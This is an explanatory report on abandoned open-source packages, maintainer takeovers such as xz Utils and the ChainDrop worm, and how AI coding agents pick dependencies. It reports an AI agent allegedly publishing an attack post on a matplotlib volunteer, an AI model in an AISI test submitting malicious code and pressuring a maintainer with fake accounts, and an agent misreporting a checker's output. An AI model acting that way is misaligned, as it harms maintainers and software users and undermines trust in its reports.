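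None of the 33 developers Miller interviewed had suffered a security vulnerability through an abandoned package. This is the best evidence against treating each maintainer's departure as an emergency, and it supports the developers who prefer to wait until something breaks. But the interviews took place around 2022, when hardly anyone was searching abandoned packages for flaws, and a developer might not know that an attacker had exploited one.

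### The retirement of Ingress NGINX

Companies use Kubernetes, an open-source system, to run their applications across groups of machines called clusters. For years, many relied on a component called Ingress NGINX to direct incoming web traffic to the right application. It is built around the NGINX web server, a separate project that still has maintainers.

Two Kubernetes committees wrote in *Ingress NGINX* (2026) that one or two people had maintained the component in their free time for several years. They cited research by the monitoring company Datadog that about half of cloud-based Kubernetes environments relied on it. The Next Web (2026) puts the share at 41% to 50% of Kubernetes clusters reachable from the internet. These figures count installations, so the number of firms is unknown but must be very large. SUSE and IBM shipped Ingress NGINX as the default in Kubernetes products, so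 some of their customers may never have chosen it.

The maintainers of Ingress NGINX said in 2024 that they planned to wind the project down and build a successor. Hardly anyone offered to help with either, and the successor never matured. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025), published on 12 November 2025, announced "best-effort maintenance" until March 2026, which gave firms four months to move to something else. Existing installations would keep working, so firms could easily miss the notice or put off acting on it.

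Replacing Ingress NGINX is awkward because no alternative accepts all the same settings. Before switching, a firm has to find every cluster that uses it, translate the traffic rules, and test that encryption and access restrictions still work. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, collected accounts from several users. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, about 60% of deployments relied on Ingress NGINX at the end of 2025. The change was easy where CERN controlled the configuration. In many other cases the settings came with software from other projects, and CERN had to wait for those projects to support the new method or contribute that support itself. Boeing had to plan the switch across public cloud services, its own data centres, systems with no internet connection and clusters it delivers to customers.

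Heinan Cabouly, who leads a team at a medical-device company, told TechTarget for *CNCF Ingress Nginx retirement could leave some users at risk* that he expected the change to take longer, about nine months, because American and European regulators require his company to document and check such changes. He had also heard of the retirement late. He moved the live systems to an Amazon tool as a stopgap. Other specialists told TechTarget that cases like his were relatively rare and that many companies had already switched. But a firm that began a nine-month migration on the day of the announcement would have finished in August 2026.

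By then the firm would have missed at least two fixes. On 13 March, the maintainer James Strong (2026) wrote in *Ingress-nginx final releases* that the project would not patch flaws reported after the retirement, or flaws in the components that Ingress NGINX includes. One more security release followed. In May, depthfirst's *NGINX Rift* disclosed a critical flaw in NGINX itself, which had gone unnoticed for 18 years until the company's AI system found it. NGINX's maintainers released a fix on 13 May. According to HeroDevs, the flawed code is also in the last version of Ingress NGINX, which will never get a corrected release. HeroDevs reported another such flaw in July.

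HeroDevs sells a patched version of the retired component, so it profits from alarm, but its technical claim is plausible because Ingress NGINX includes a version of NGINX within the affected range. The flaw works only with certain settings, and its existence doesn't show that any firm was harmed through the retired component. Still, a firm could easily have overlooked the danger. The government alert *CVE-2026-42945 affecting NGINX*, from NCSC New Zealand, lists many affected products but not the retired component. It does list NGINX Ingress Controller, a commercial product with a confusingly similar name.

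More volunteers might not have saved the project by the end. The Kubernetes committees wrote that maintaining it was no longer possible "even if resources did materialize", because its design made security flaws worse. For example, a feature once considered helpful let users insert arbitrary NGINX settings, which attackers could abuse. Companies can evidently keep patching the old code, since HeroDevs sells patched versions and the security company Chainguard maintains a fork without adding features, but patches don't fix the design. Help would have been far more useful several years earlier, when fewer firms depended on the risky features and a few paid engineers could have removed them.

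### How much of this can be traced to AI

The Kubernetes committees said they were retiring Ingress NGINX because of its ageing design and years of too few maintainers, a shortage that long predated coding agents. AI played no visible part in the decision, but an AI system later found a flaw that the project could no longer fix.

Neither Nesbitt nor Miller measured what share of departures AI has caused, but the dates of their data set some limits on that share. Miller's 15% comes entirely from 2015 to 2020, so maintainers were abandoning popular packages in large numbers before anyone had an AI agent. In Nesbitt's count, the 391 dead repositories without an archive notice had shown no response for a year, so their maintainers had stopped responding by about May 2025, when coding agents were only beginning to spread. Some of the 322 archived projects may have closed later, and AI could have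 been a reason for some of those closures.

Nesbitt's *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes 28 ways for a project to fail. Maintainers change jobs, and some new employers don't allow outside work. Students graduate and leave their research software behind. A grant ends, or a company lays off the team maintaining a project and forgets it owns the project. Some worn-out maintainers still correct spelling mistakes but can't face a difficult bug. Others have quarrelled with a colleague who can block their changes. The list also includes hostile takeovers and obsolescence, which happens when a language gains a built-in feature that does the package's job. Only one entry involves AI, and it describes coding agents that keep a project looking busy after the people have gone.

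The list doesn't show how common each cause is, and some departures caused by AI could be counted under an older cause. A maintainer who quits after a year of reading worthless AI-written reports would probably be listed under burnout. Miller expects more abandonment if AI-written contributions wear maintainers out faster. As an example of something that could drive a maintainer away, she describes a February 2026 incident in which a volunteer for matplotlib, a Python package for drawing charts, rejected a change from an AI agent and the agent allegedly published a blog post attacking him. How far the agent acted on its own is disputed.

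If AI raised the abandonment rate by half, an application with 1,180 components would lose about 43 maintained packages a year, instead of the 29 expected at Miller's rate. That would be a serious increase, but two thirds of the losses would have happened without AI, so a firm that prepared only for the AI-related ones would miss most of the problem. The increase would also take a long time to show up, because Miller's method counts a package whose maintainer left without notice only after two years of silence. A maintainer who left this way in the summer of 2026 would not appear in a similar study until the summer of 2028.

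## Takeover and sabotage of packages with few maintainers

A package with a hostile maintainer can be more dangerous than one with no maintainer. An attacker can get publishing rights by helping a tired maintainer until the maintainer hands them over, or by stealing an account. An owner can also sabotage their own package. A shortage of maintainers contributes a lot to handovers but much less to account theft, which was behind the large attacks of 2025 and 2026.

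### How xz Utils got a second maintainer

Linux systems use xz Utils, a set of compression tools, for many jobs, including compressing the Linux kernel. Lasse Collin designed its file format between 2005 and 2008 with some help, and by 2022 he was maintaining the project more or less alone. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox reconstructs what happened next from public emails and code changes.

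Someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement in October 2021 and several more over the following months. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the project's mailing list that Tan's changes were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that he had too little time and energy for the project and that something had to change. He added that Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role.

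In June Kumar wrote that the maintainer had lost interest or no longer cared. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, limited what he could do. He reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it, but "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand one of the two versions over to someone else. By the end of the month Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

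Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities created to push Collin into giving Tan more control. Neither wrote to the list again, and the journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data.

By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time. Over the next ten months Tan arranged to receive the fault reports from a Google testing service and gained control of the project's web page. The first release with a hidden backdoor followed on 24 February 2024. On affected Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command over the internet without logging in.

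Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on a test machine had become slow. He privately warned the Linux distributions on 28 March, 33 days after the release, and published his findings the next day. In the meantime, Tan lobbied a Fedora developer to include the new version, and unfamiliar accounts pressed Debian to do the same. On the day Freund sent his warning, Tan also asked Ubuntu to adopt it.

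The backdoor had reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta. Companies mostly run their servers on stable releases, so few firms were exposed. But Fedora and Ubuntu had stable releases due in April, and if the backdoor had gone undetected for a few more weeks, it could have reached a very large number of company servers.

Better support would probably have made this attack much harder. The pressure worked because the complaints were partly true: changes were waiting, and Collin was overstretched. A paid colleague could have cleared the backlog, and a second established maintainer might have looked more closely at what Tan was releasing. The attack might still have succeeded, because Tan did two years of competent work, and the maintainers of a well-staffed project would also have welcomed such a contributor.

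AI played no part in Collin's exhaustion, which he described months before ChatGPT appeared. The xz Utils case shows that an overworked maintainer is a security risk, whatever caused the overwork. If AI-written reports wear out more maintainers, more of them will be in the position Collin was in when Tan offered to help. A firm checking on xz in 2023 would have been reassured. Nesbitt points out that a project in hostile hands can look healthier than before, because the new maintainer is doing the work.

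In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off safeguards against misuse, so the incident doesn't show how likely this is in ordinary use. But it suggests that invented complainants like Kumar and Ens could become much easier to create.

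### Event-stream, colors and faker

The developer who wrote event-stream, a JavaScript package, had lost interest in it by 2018 and gave it to a volunteer who, in Nesbitt's words, "asked nicely". The new owner then slipped code for stealing cryptocurrency into another package that event-stream installed. The code targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet made by the payments company BitPay. It had been public for about seven weeks when a programmer investigating an odd warning message found it. If one of the companies using event-stream had paid somebody to maintain it, the original developer would have had no reason to give it to a stranger.

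A package's owner can sabotage it with the access he already has. In January 2022 the developer of colors, which colours text on a programmer's screen, and faker, which generates sample data, deliberately broke both. Programs that used colors, including some built with Amazon's Cloud Development Kit, began printing endless gibberish. Users noticed almost at once and could go back to an earlier version. The developer had written in 2020 that he would no longer support large companies with free work, so in this case payment might well have prevented the damage.

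A second maintainer would probably not have prevented some other cases on Nesbitt's list. In 2022 the owner of node-ipc released code that targeted users with Russian and Belarusian internet addresses. In 2016 the author of left-pad withdrew it from npm during a dispute with the registry. A second maintainer could have objected, but an owner can normally remove other people's publish rights first.

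### Stolen accounts on active projects

In September 2025, attackers used a phishing email to take over the npm account of a developer who maintained chalk, debug and other small JavaScript libraries. They published malicious versions of packages that together had about 2.6 billion downloads a week. Those versions were available for about two hours.

Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), appeared later that month. It steals credentials from the machines of people who install an infected package, then uses the credentials to release infected versions of packages those people maintain. A second wave followed in November 2025 and several more in 2026.

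One of the widest attacks was ChainDrop, which began on 4 August 2026 with the GitHub account of Jared Wray. He maintains keyv and cacheable, packages that other software uses to store data for quick access. According to the security company Cycode, the first malicious change appeared at 09:02 UTC and the infected version of keyv at 09:35. Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got into the account. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs spotted the malicious change in keyv's public code. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) records that a warning about keyv appeared in a public database at 11:19, less than two hours after the release, but the worm was already spreading by itself. According to StepSecurity, another security company, it had reached 433 more packages by 13:20.

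*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) names Deliveroo, Picsart and Qlik among the firms whose packages the worm infected. Integrity360 also lists ServiceTitan. Since the worm spreads through stolen credentials, someone with publish rights at each firm, or an automated system there, had presumably installed an infected package first.

Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* gives infection counts ranging from about 400 to more than 2,200. Much of the difference depends on whether people count packages or versions. Integrity360, for example, found 2,251 infected versions of 452 packages.

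The number of infected machines was surely far below the two billion in Muncaster's headline, but nobody has published a good estimate. Two billion is the number of times people and machines normally install these packages in a month, or roughly 2.8 million times an hour, including all the older, clean versions. Keyv alone accounted for more than 600 million of those monthly downloads, according to Elastic Security Labs. Its infected version was 6.0.0, the first in a new major series, so software that had asked for version 5 would not have installed it automatically. Most of the other infected packages had ordinary version numbers, which an installation program would accept as a routine update.

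Large companies had the same trouble in 2026. Snyk reported that attackers released infected versions of four packages from the business software company SAP on 29 April. On 11 May they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular family of tools for building websites, in six minutes, according to Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm*. Unit 42 found that in June an attacker used the GitHub account of an employee at Red Hat, which sells Linux to companies, to infect at least 32 packages, which together had only about 80,000 downloads a week.

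PyPI had smaller but similar incidents. In October, attackers used a leaked access key that its owners had failed to cancel to take over a release system and publish a malicious version of a package, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). On 17 November, someone released two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python package for building AI agents. They were designed to steal the credentials companies use for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for their automated build systems, according to Markovic's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026).

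In OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026), the volunteers who found the Microsoft releases concluded that someone had probably taken over a legitimate account. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* reports that the hijack lasted 45 minutes. Five days later, Microsoft had not explained how it happened. Any firm whose systems installed the package that evening has to assume that the attackers have its credentials, even if it has since removed the package.

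### Whether more maintainers would have stopped the thefts

Microsoft, SAP and Red Hat can afford to pay maintainers, and keyv was an active project. These thefts are therefore much weaker evidence for the warning than xz Utils is. A thief wants a package that many people install and update promptly, which is more likely to be a busy project than a neglected one.

Having few maintainers may still have made ChainDrop worse. Elastic Security Labs found that the worm infected every package for which Wray had publish rights, including several with tens or hundreds of millions of monthly downloads. If more people had shared those packages, each with rights to only a few, one stolen account would have done less damage. Requiring a second person to approve every release might have stopped the attack altogether, but a project with one maintainer can't do that. Nesbitt counted 1,414 dead or dormant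 packages with a single publishing account.

But having enough people doesn't help if nobody sets up the approval step. SAP has thousands of programmers, but one of its developers, quoted by Snyk, explained that the attacker could publish because the company's automated release system had permission to do so "without any manual approval gate".

Registries offer some protection through Trusted Publishing, which allows only an approved build system to release a package, so there is no long-lived key to steal. The security company Endor Labs found that only 14% of the previously compromised npm packages in its sample used it (Salmon, 2026, *Malware surge in open source software alarms firms*). A maintainer with more time might have set it up. However, the June 2026 attack on one vendor went through Trusted Publishing, according to a Databricks study summarised in EconoTimes' *Compromised npm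 packages account for most exposure in study*. The infected keyv package also carried a valid signature. According to OSV, such a signature verifies how a package was built but not that its source code was clean.

The thefts were discovered much faster than the handovers, within hours for chalk and keyv compared with about five weeks for xz and seven for event-stream. This is partly because security companies now scan new releases continuously, which few did in 2018. A thief also has to act before the real owner notices, whereas Tan was a legitimate maintainer and could take as long as necessary. An absent owner would not notice a theft, so a firm using the package would rely entirely on outsiders to report it.

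### How much malware there is

Vendors' totals give little idea of how often packages are taken over or sabotaged. Sonatype (2026), which sells tools for blocking bad packages, says it has identified 1.233 million malicious packages, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* reports that 454,648 of them were new in 2025. Most packages in counts like these were malicious from the start. Their creators upload them by the thousand, often under names that resemble real ones, and hardly anyone installs them. IndonesianFoods, an automated spam campaign that Sonatype mentions, had published about 44,000 packages by November 2025. If Sonatype counted them all, that campaign accounts for nearly a tenth of its total for the year.

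Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* counts incidents instead of packages, and Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* counts campaigns, so a worm that infects 400 packages appears once. All of these companies sell security products, yet their figures differ by a factor of thousands:

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | New malicious packages | 2025 | 454,648 |
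| Databricks, in EconoTimes | Malicious npm packages that a second source confirmed | December 2025 to October 2026 | About 5,400 |
| Rubrik Zero Labs | Supply-chain incidents | January to July 2026 | Over 400 |
| Phoenix Security | Attack campaigns | June 2024 to June 2026 | 59 |

Endor Labs reported that 51% of the packages it analysed in 2025 contained malware, and Salmon repeats the figure. That share can't hold for npm as a whole, because any application with a thousand packages would then almost certainly contain malware. The sample must have consisted largely of packages already under suspicion.

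The Databricks count is the most useful for a firm because it separates hijacked packages from those that attackers created themselves. EconoTimes reports that hijacked packages made up only 7% of the total, or about 380, but more than 99% of the download exposure. Exposure was measured by how popular a package was when Databricks scanned it, not by how many people installed the malicious version. Most of the hijacks happened in three waves, in May, June and August, with only a few a month otherwise.

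Koren and colleagues counted 392,828 JavaScript projects that others depend on. If all 380 hijacked packages were among them, about 0.1% would be hijacked each year, compared with the 2.4% annual abandonment rate that Miller found. The true hijack rate for a company's dependencies is probably higher, since attackers prefer popular packages. A hijack is also more urgent than an abandonment, because attackers can steal a firm's passwords within minutes.

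Evidence that AI has changed attackers' targets is mixed. Endor Labs' chief executive, Varun Badhwar, told Salmon that malware aimed at AI coding agents was increasing. Databricks measured a slightly different category, packages that try to steal AI developers' credentials, and found that they stayed between 1% and 4% of the monthly total.

Databricks also found that most hijackers used a legitimate account and left the list of owners unchanged. A handover like the one at event-stream would normally change that list, so account theft seems to have been far more common on npm in this period than handovers by willing or exhausted maintainers. But the study could only include handovers that had already led to malware. Tan published xz releases for 11 months before the first one with a backdoor, and nobody would have counted the project as compromised during that time.

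## How coding agents choose packages, and how a firm can check who maintains them

Koren and colleagues warn that developers may not know which packages an agent has used. This would be less of a worry if agents chose well. Researchers have tested whether agents favour packages that are already popular, declare old or vulnerable versions, or name packages that don't exist. The results depend a good deal on whether the agent looks anything up or relies on memory.

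### Whether agents favour popular packages

Hackaday claims that agents choose whatever packages were most common in their training data. The best support for this comes from older models answering single prompts. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 525 Python tasks without saying which packages to use. Each model used 32 to 39 packages across all the tasks, about as many as the 34 used in the benchmark's own solutions.

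The individual choices are better evidence. The models used NumPy, a package for numerical work, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose benchmark solutions didn't use it. When Twist and colleagues asked for a web server, the models used Flask, released in 2010, in 88% of responses and FastAPI, a 2018 alternative that was gaining GitHub stars faster, in 9%.

Batikas (2026), in *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software*, examined whether such habits change what real projects depend on. GitHub Copilot fully supported Python but not the programming language R, so the study compared 1,351 packages that exist for both languages before and after access to Copilot widened in October 2021. Python projects' dependencies became slightly more concentrated, as if 28 of 961 equally popular packages had disappeared. Models like Copilot's suggested the most depended-on quarter of packages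 2.33 times as often. The models' suggestions predicted which packages gained, but a package's frequency in the training data did not. For that generation of tools, the findings roughly support Hackaday's claim that dependencies would become more concentrated, but training-data frequency was probably not the cause.

The effect is only about 3%, though Batikas expects agents to have a larger one because they can add a dependency without a person deciding to. The evidence on agents so far is mixed. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests that five coding agents wrote for projects with more than 100 stars. The agents imported 3,988 different external packages, which seems to contradict Hackaday. But an agent working on an existing project mostly uses the packages already there, so much of this variety may come from people's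 earlier choices. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a dependency. Together they added 1,119 different packages, many of them in a few pull requests that set up whole new projects.

*What Fable Actually Chooses* comes closer to vibe coding, which often starts from an almost empty project. For the study, the benchmarking company Amplifying asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to add features such as payments and caching to four starter projects, without naming a tool. Amplifying could identify a choice in 761 of the 810 responses. In some categories Fable always chose the incumbent: GitHub Actions all 55 times for automated building and testing, and Stripe all 21 times for payments. In others it preferred newcomers. It chose Drizzle, a lightweight package for working with databases, 13 times and the better-known Prisma once.

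The most common choice was to use no outside tool. Fable 5 wrote the feature itself in 21.4% of cases, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For caching (storing data for quick reuse), the share rose from zero to 57%. Amplifying sells private benchmarks to tool makers, who want to learn why models don't choose their products, and the choices include paid services as well as packages. Still, if other models behave the same way, firms will have fewer dependencies and more code of their own to maintain. They won't risk a volunteer abandoning that code, but they will have to find and fix its faults without outside help.

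How often a package appears in training data is therefore a poor guide to whether current agents will choose it, although they still default to one product in some categories. Popularity wouldn't protect a firm much against abandonment anyway, since the npm packages that Miller recorded as abandoned had been about as popular as the rest.

### Old and vulnerable versions

A coding agent can choose a good package but declare an out-of-date version of it. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 programming tasks, three times each. The prompts asked for a feature without mentioning dependencies. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, declared an out-of-date version in 42 of 146 usable runs (29%). OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so in 54 of 139 (39%).

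Most of these cases involved GitHub Actions, which offers ready-made steps for building and testing software, versioned like packages. GitHub Actions has no installation command that looks up the newest release, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory, and these were out of date in all 60 runs. They typically asked for version 4 of a step whose latest release was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. In 61 usable runs with npm and PyPI packages, neither agent declared an old version, mainly because they used commands that fetch the newest one.

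Sharma and colleagues count any version requirement that excludes the latest release as stale, including some that agents chose deliberately because the project had to work with older software. The latest release also isn't always the safest. For a few hours in August, the newest version of keyv contained the ChainDrop worm.

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, measured vulnerable choices directly, using 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by agents and people. They counted a version as vulnerable only if someone had published the flaw before the pull request:

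| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a safe version was available | 87% | 83% |
| Of these, the fix required a new major version | 37% | 13% |

The last row may matter most to a firm, because somebody may have to adapt the application to the new major version. Agents also introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. But Singla and colleagues don't know whether agents and people were doing similar work. If maintainers kept the security upgrades and gave agents the new features, that alone would make people look better.

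The total number of dependencies added by agents is also uncertain. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128, but the percentages reported by Singla and colleagues work out to about 24,000, even though both studies used the same collection of pull requests. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but that probably doesn't explain an elevenfold difference.

### Packages that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent package names. This is usually harmless, because the registry has no package by that name and the installation fails. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who guesses which names models will invent can publish malware under them. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

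Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the questions from an earlier study to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 answers in April. Each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names it gave. The earlier study had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. The best commercial models have barely improved since then. Open models may have caught up with them, though Churilov tested only one.

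Package hallucination rates are easy to overstate. Djire (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that earlier methods had counted some languages' built-in modules as invented packages. Churilov had made different mistakes, such as counting correct code as hallucinated when a package's name in the code differed from its name on the registry. Correcting these mistakes in November lowered the rates by about a fifth.

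Attackers have made little use of these names so far. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using them. However, all five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several AI companies' models. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware.

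Agents that can consult a registry, which Churilov did not test, probably install fewer invented packages than these rates suggest, but they can still install some. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen of the security company Aikido, describes an invented npm package name, react-codeshift. A model made up the name, and people copied it between instruction files for agents until 237 GitHub repositories contained it. In January 2026, Eriksen registered the name by publishing an empty package, which began to receive downloads.

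Checking that a package name exists doesn't protect a firm if someone has already registered the name a model invented. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small, locally run models already existed on PyPI, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. In Djire's tests, letting a model retrieve information about real packages before it answered lowered the rate of invented names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and language.

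A program outside the model can enforce some rules more reliably. Sharma and colleagues built YUL, which compares each dependency an agent declares with the registry and blocks the change if the package doesn't exist or the version is old. With YUL running, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first declared an old version, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. DeepSeek's output sometimes described YUL's message as a possible attack, and in one run it repeatedly stated that version 7 of a GitHub Actions step did not exist. YUL doesn't check whether anyone still maintains a package.

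### Finding out who maintains the components

Julian Gericke of LSD Open told TechCentral that fast AI coding would probably flood the market with open-source projects, and companies would struggle to tell which are well written, well maintained and backed by a good team. This seems likely, because an agent can give a weekend project the documentation, tests and tidy code that once suggested a serious team. A firm can learn more from how a project's maintainers respond when someone needs their help.

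A firm should first list its components in a software bill of materials (SBOM). It should generate the SBOM from the finished application as well as from the files that declare its dependencies, since Black Duck's automated methods found only 84% of components. The SBOM should give each component's exact version and the package that brought it in. The firm needs a new SBOM for every release, because an agent may have added a dependency in any change. It also needs a separate list of build steps and developer tools, because an SBOM of the finished application would leave out those that never become part of it, such as the GitHub Actions steps on which both agents did worst.

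Next, the firm matches each package to the repository where people work on its code. Registries usually show a link, but they rely on publishers to supply it, so it may be missing, out of date or false. A package with no working link deserves a closer look. Several packages often come from one repository, so at the ratio in Nesbitt's count, a firm with 1,100 components would have about 750 repositories to check.

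For each repository, the firm then checks whether people filed issues or pull requests in the past year, and whether anyone with write access dealt with one by replying, closing an issue, accepting a change or publishing a release. GitHub marks comments by a project's owners and members, which makes this easier. Automatic activity, such as a bot closing old issues that nobody has answered, doesn't count.

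Some repositories will have had no reports, so a lack of replies is weak evidence that no one maintains them. It makes sense for the firm to look for a published security contact and write only about the packages that matter most. If every company wrote to ask whether anyone still maintains each small package, it would create the kind of extra work that wears maintainers out.

The next step is to count the accounts with publish rights, which npm and PyPI list on each package's page. A package with only one such account carries the most risk, but a second account may belong to the same person or to someone who left years ago, so the firm should also check who made the recent releases.

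Sorting the same list by account is useful because it shows how many of the firm's components each account can change. Before the ChainDrop attack, a firm that looked at each package separately would have missed how many of its packages Jared Wray's account could change.

Finally, the firm ranks the components by what an attacker could reach through them. The insurer's list might begin like this (all the entries are invented):

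| Component | Has a person answered in the past year? | Accounts that can publish | What an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo resizer | No, despite six reports | 1 | Opens any file a customer uploads |
| PDF writer | Yes, once | 1 | Handles text that customers type |
| Testing tool | Yes, every week | 6 | Runs on machines that hold developers' passwords |
| List comparer | Nobody has asked | 1 | Almost nothing |

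The insurer should deal with the photo resizer first, since anyone on the internet can send it a malicious file and nobody would fix the flaw that the file exploits. The list comparer can wait, even though its maintainer may be gone. The testing tool is well maintained and never handles customers' data, but malware in a hijacked package can run as soon as someone installs it, even if the application never calls the package's code. The insurer therefore needs to consider every package it installs.

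xz would have passed these checks in 2023, so a firm should also save the list of publishing accounts and look into any new account that appears on it. This won't reveal whether an existing account has been stolen.

### Commit dates, stars and health scores

Checking hundreds of repositories this way takes time, so firms want a number they can look up instead. The date of the last commit is the simplest, but it can mislead them about whether anyone maintains the package. A forty-line package finished in 2019 looks abandoned, though its author may still answer email the same day. An automated dependency updater may commit every week to a project whose code no person has looked at for two years.

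Stars are no better, because people rarely take them back when a maintainer leaves. They can also be bought. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether extra stars increase a package's use. From 622 Python packages that were new to PyPI in April 2023, they picked 100 at random and asked people they knew to star them. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of those packages. By the end, the typical package among the other 75 had 19 more stars than the untreated packages, and those with bought stars had 69 more. Three months later, Shen and Sood detected no effect on downloads, reported issues or proposed changes.

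In a second experiment, Shen and Sood used a script to download randomly chosen packages repeatedly, raising the typical download count from about 20 to 100. Again they found no detectable effect on later downloads or repository activity.

Developers were apparently not drawn to a package by a few dozen extra stars, which is mildly reassuring. But the experiments were too small to detect a few extra users, and one company installing a malicious package could be enough for an attacker. The experiments also show that an outsider can easily change star and download counts, so a firm that approves packages above some threshold of either is relying on figures that an attacker can buy or generate. In the later journal version, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) warn that the threat may grow in agentic coding, where people scrutinise choices less.

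Automated health scores typically combine signals like these with others, such as whether the project has a security policy. They can be useful for sorting a long list, but a single score doesn't show which signals produced it. Suppose a tool gives up to five points for recent commits, three for popularity and two for a written security policy. A popular project with a security policy could score ten even if a bot makes all the commits and no person maintains it, while the finished forty-line package might score two. The firm would do better to check the signals separately and give most weight to whether a person has responded.

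### A worked estimate for one application

Take an application with 1,100 components that happens to match Nesbitt's overall shares. About 12.1% of them, or 133, would be dead in his sense, with an archived repository or no response to reports. Suppose each dead component has a 1% chance per year that someone publishes a serious flaw in it. The chance that a given component gets through the year without one is 0.99, and if the components are independent, the chance that all 133 do is 0.99^133, or about 26%. The chance of at least one serious flaw that nobody is there to fix is then

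1 − 0.99^133 ≈ 74%

The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the true rate. Nesbitt found 110 advisories without a fixed version, which allow a rough check. If 12.1% of his 8,606 packages are dead, that is about 1,040 packages. If all 110 advisories concerned those packages and had built up over ten years, there would be 11 a year, or about 1% of the number of dead packages. Some of the advisories surely concern packages that still have maintainers, and others are minor, so 1% looks high for the past. It could be too low for the next few years, because AI tools can search old code for flaws.

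The 74% figure also simplifies by treating packages as independent. One flaw can affect several related packages, as in the Rust archive packages that Edera investigated, which would make the figure somewhat too high.

Nesbitt's shares describe repositories behind the most heavily used packages, and a firm's own mix will differ. The dead share was 8% on PyPI and 20% for Go. His untested "unknown" group would add another 208 components, some of which have no maintainer either. The result changes considerably with each of these choices:

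| Assumption changed | Components counted | Chance of at least one serious flaw in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133 | 74% |
| All components from PyPI | 88 | 59% |
| All components from Go | 220 | 89% |
| Half of the unknown group also dead | 237 | 91% |
| Yearly chance of 0.2% instead of 1% | 133 | 23% |
| Only one dead component in ten reachable | 13 | 12% |

The last row makes the most difference. A flaw is reachable if the application uses the faulty code and an outsider can get data to it. The one-in-ten share is also invented, and it could be higher for an application that accepts files from strangers than for one that only staff use. But in most firms, many dead components probably do small internal jobs with data no outsider controls. With 13 reachable components, the insurer could expect such a flaw about once in eight years instead of more than once a year.

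Thirteen packages are few enough for someone to read about each one, but the risk remains if nobody acts. At the same rate, the chance of at least one serious flaw among them over five years is about 48%. Tools that trace which code an application uses can miss code that it loads only while running, so the insurer should check the other 120 packages later rather than treat them as safe.

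## What firms can do, and who could pay maintainers

Suppose the insurer learns of a serious flaw in its unattended photo resizer. It can limit the danger the same day by switching off uploads, or by moving the resizer to an isolated machine that holds no customer data. It then has time to choose a more lasting remedy:

| Remedy | Cost | Speed | Work the firm takes on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
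| Carry a patch | A few days of programming | Days | Reapplying and testing the patch with every build | The patch misses part of the flaw |
| Fork the package | About $3,000 of staff time per release cycle | Days to weeks | Finding and fixing all later faults | The employee who looks after the fork leaves |
| Switch to another package | An hour to many months of work | The same | Rewriting and retesting code | The new package loses its maintainer too |
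| Buy extended support | A subscription | Days, if a supplier covers the package | Installing the supplier's releases | The supplier doesn't cover it, or stops |
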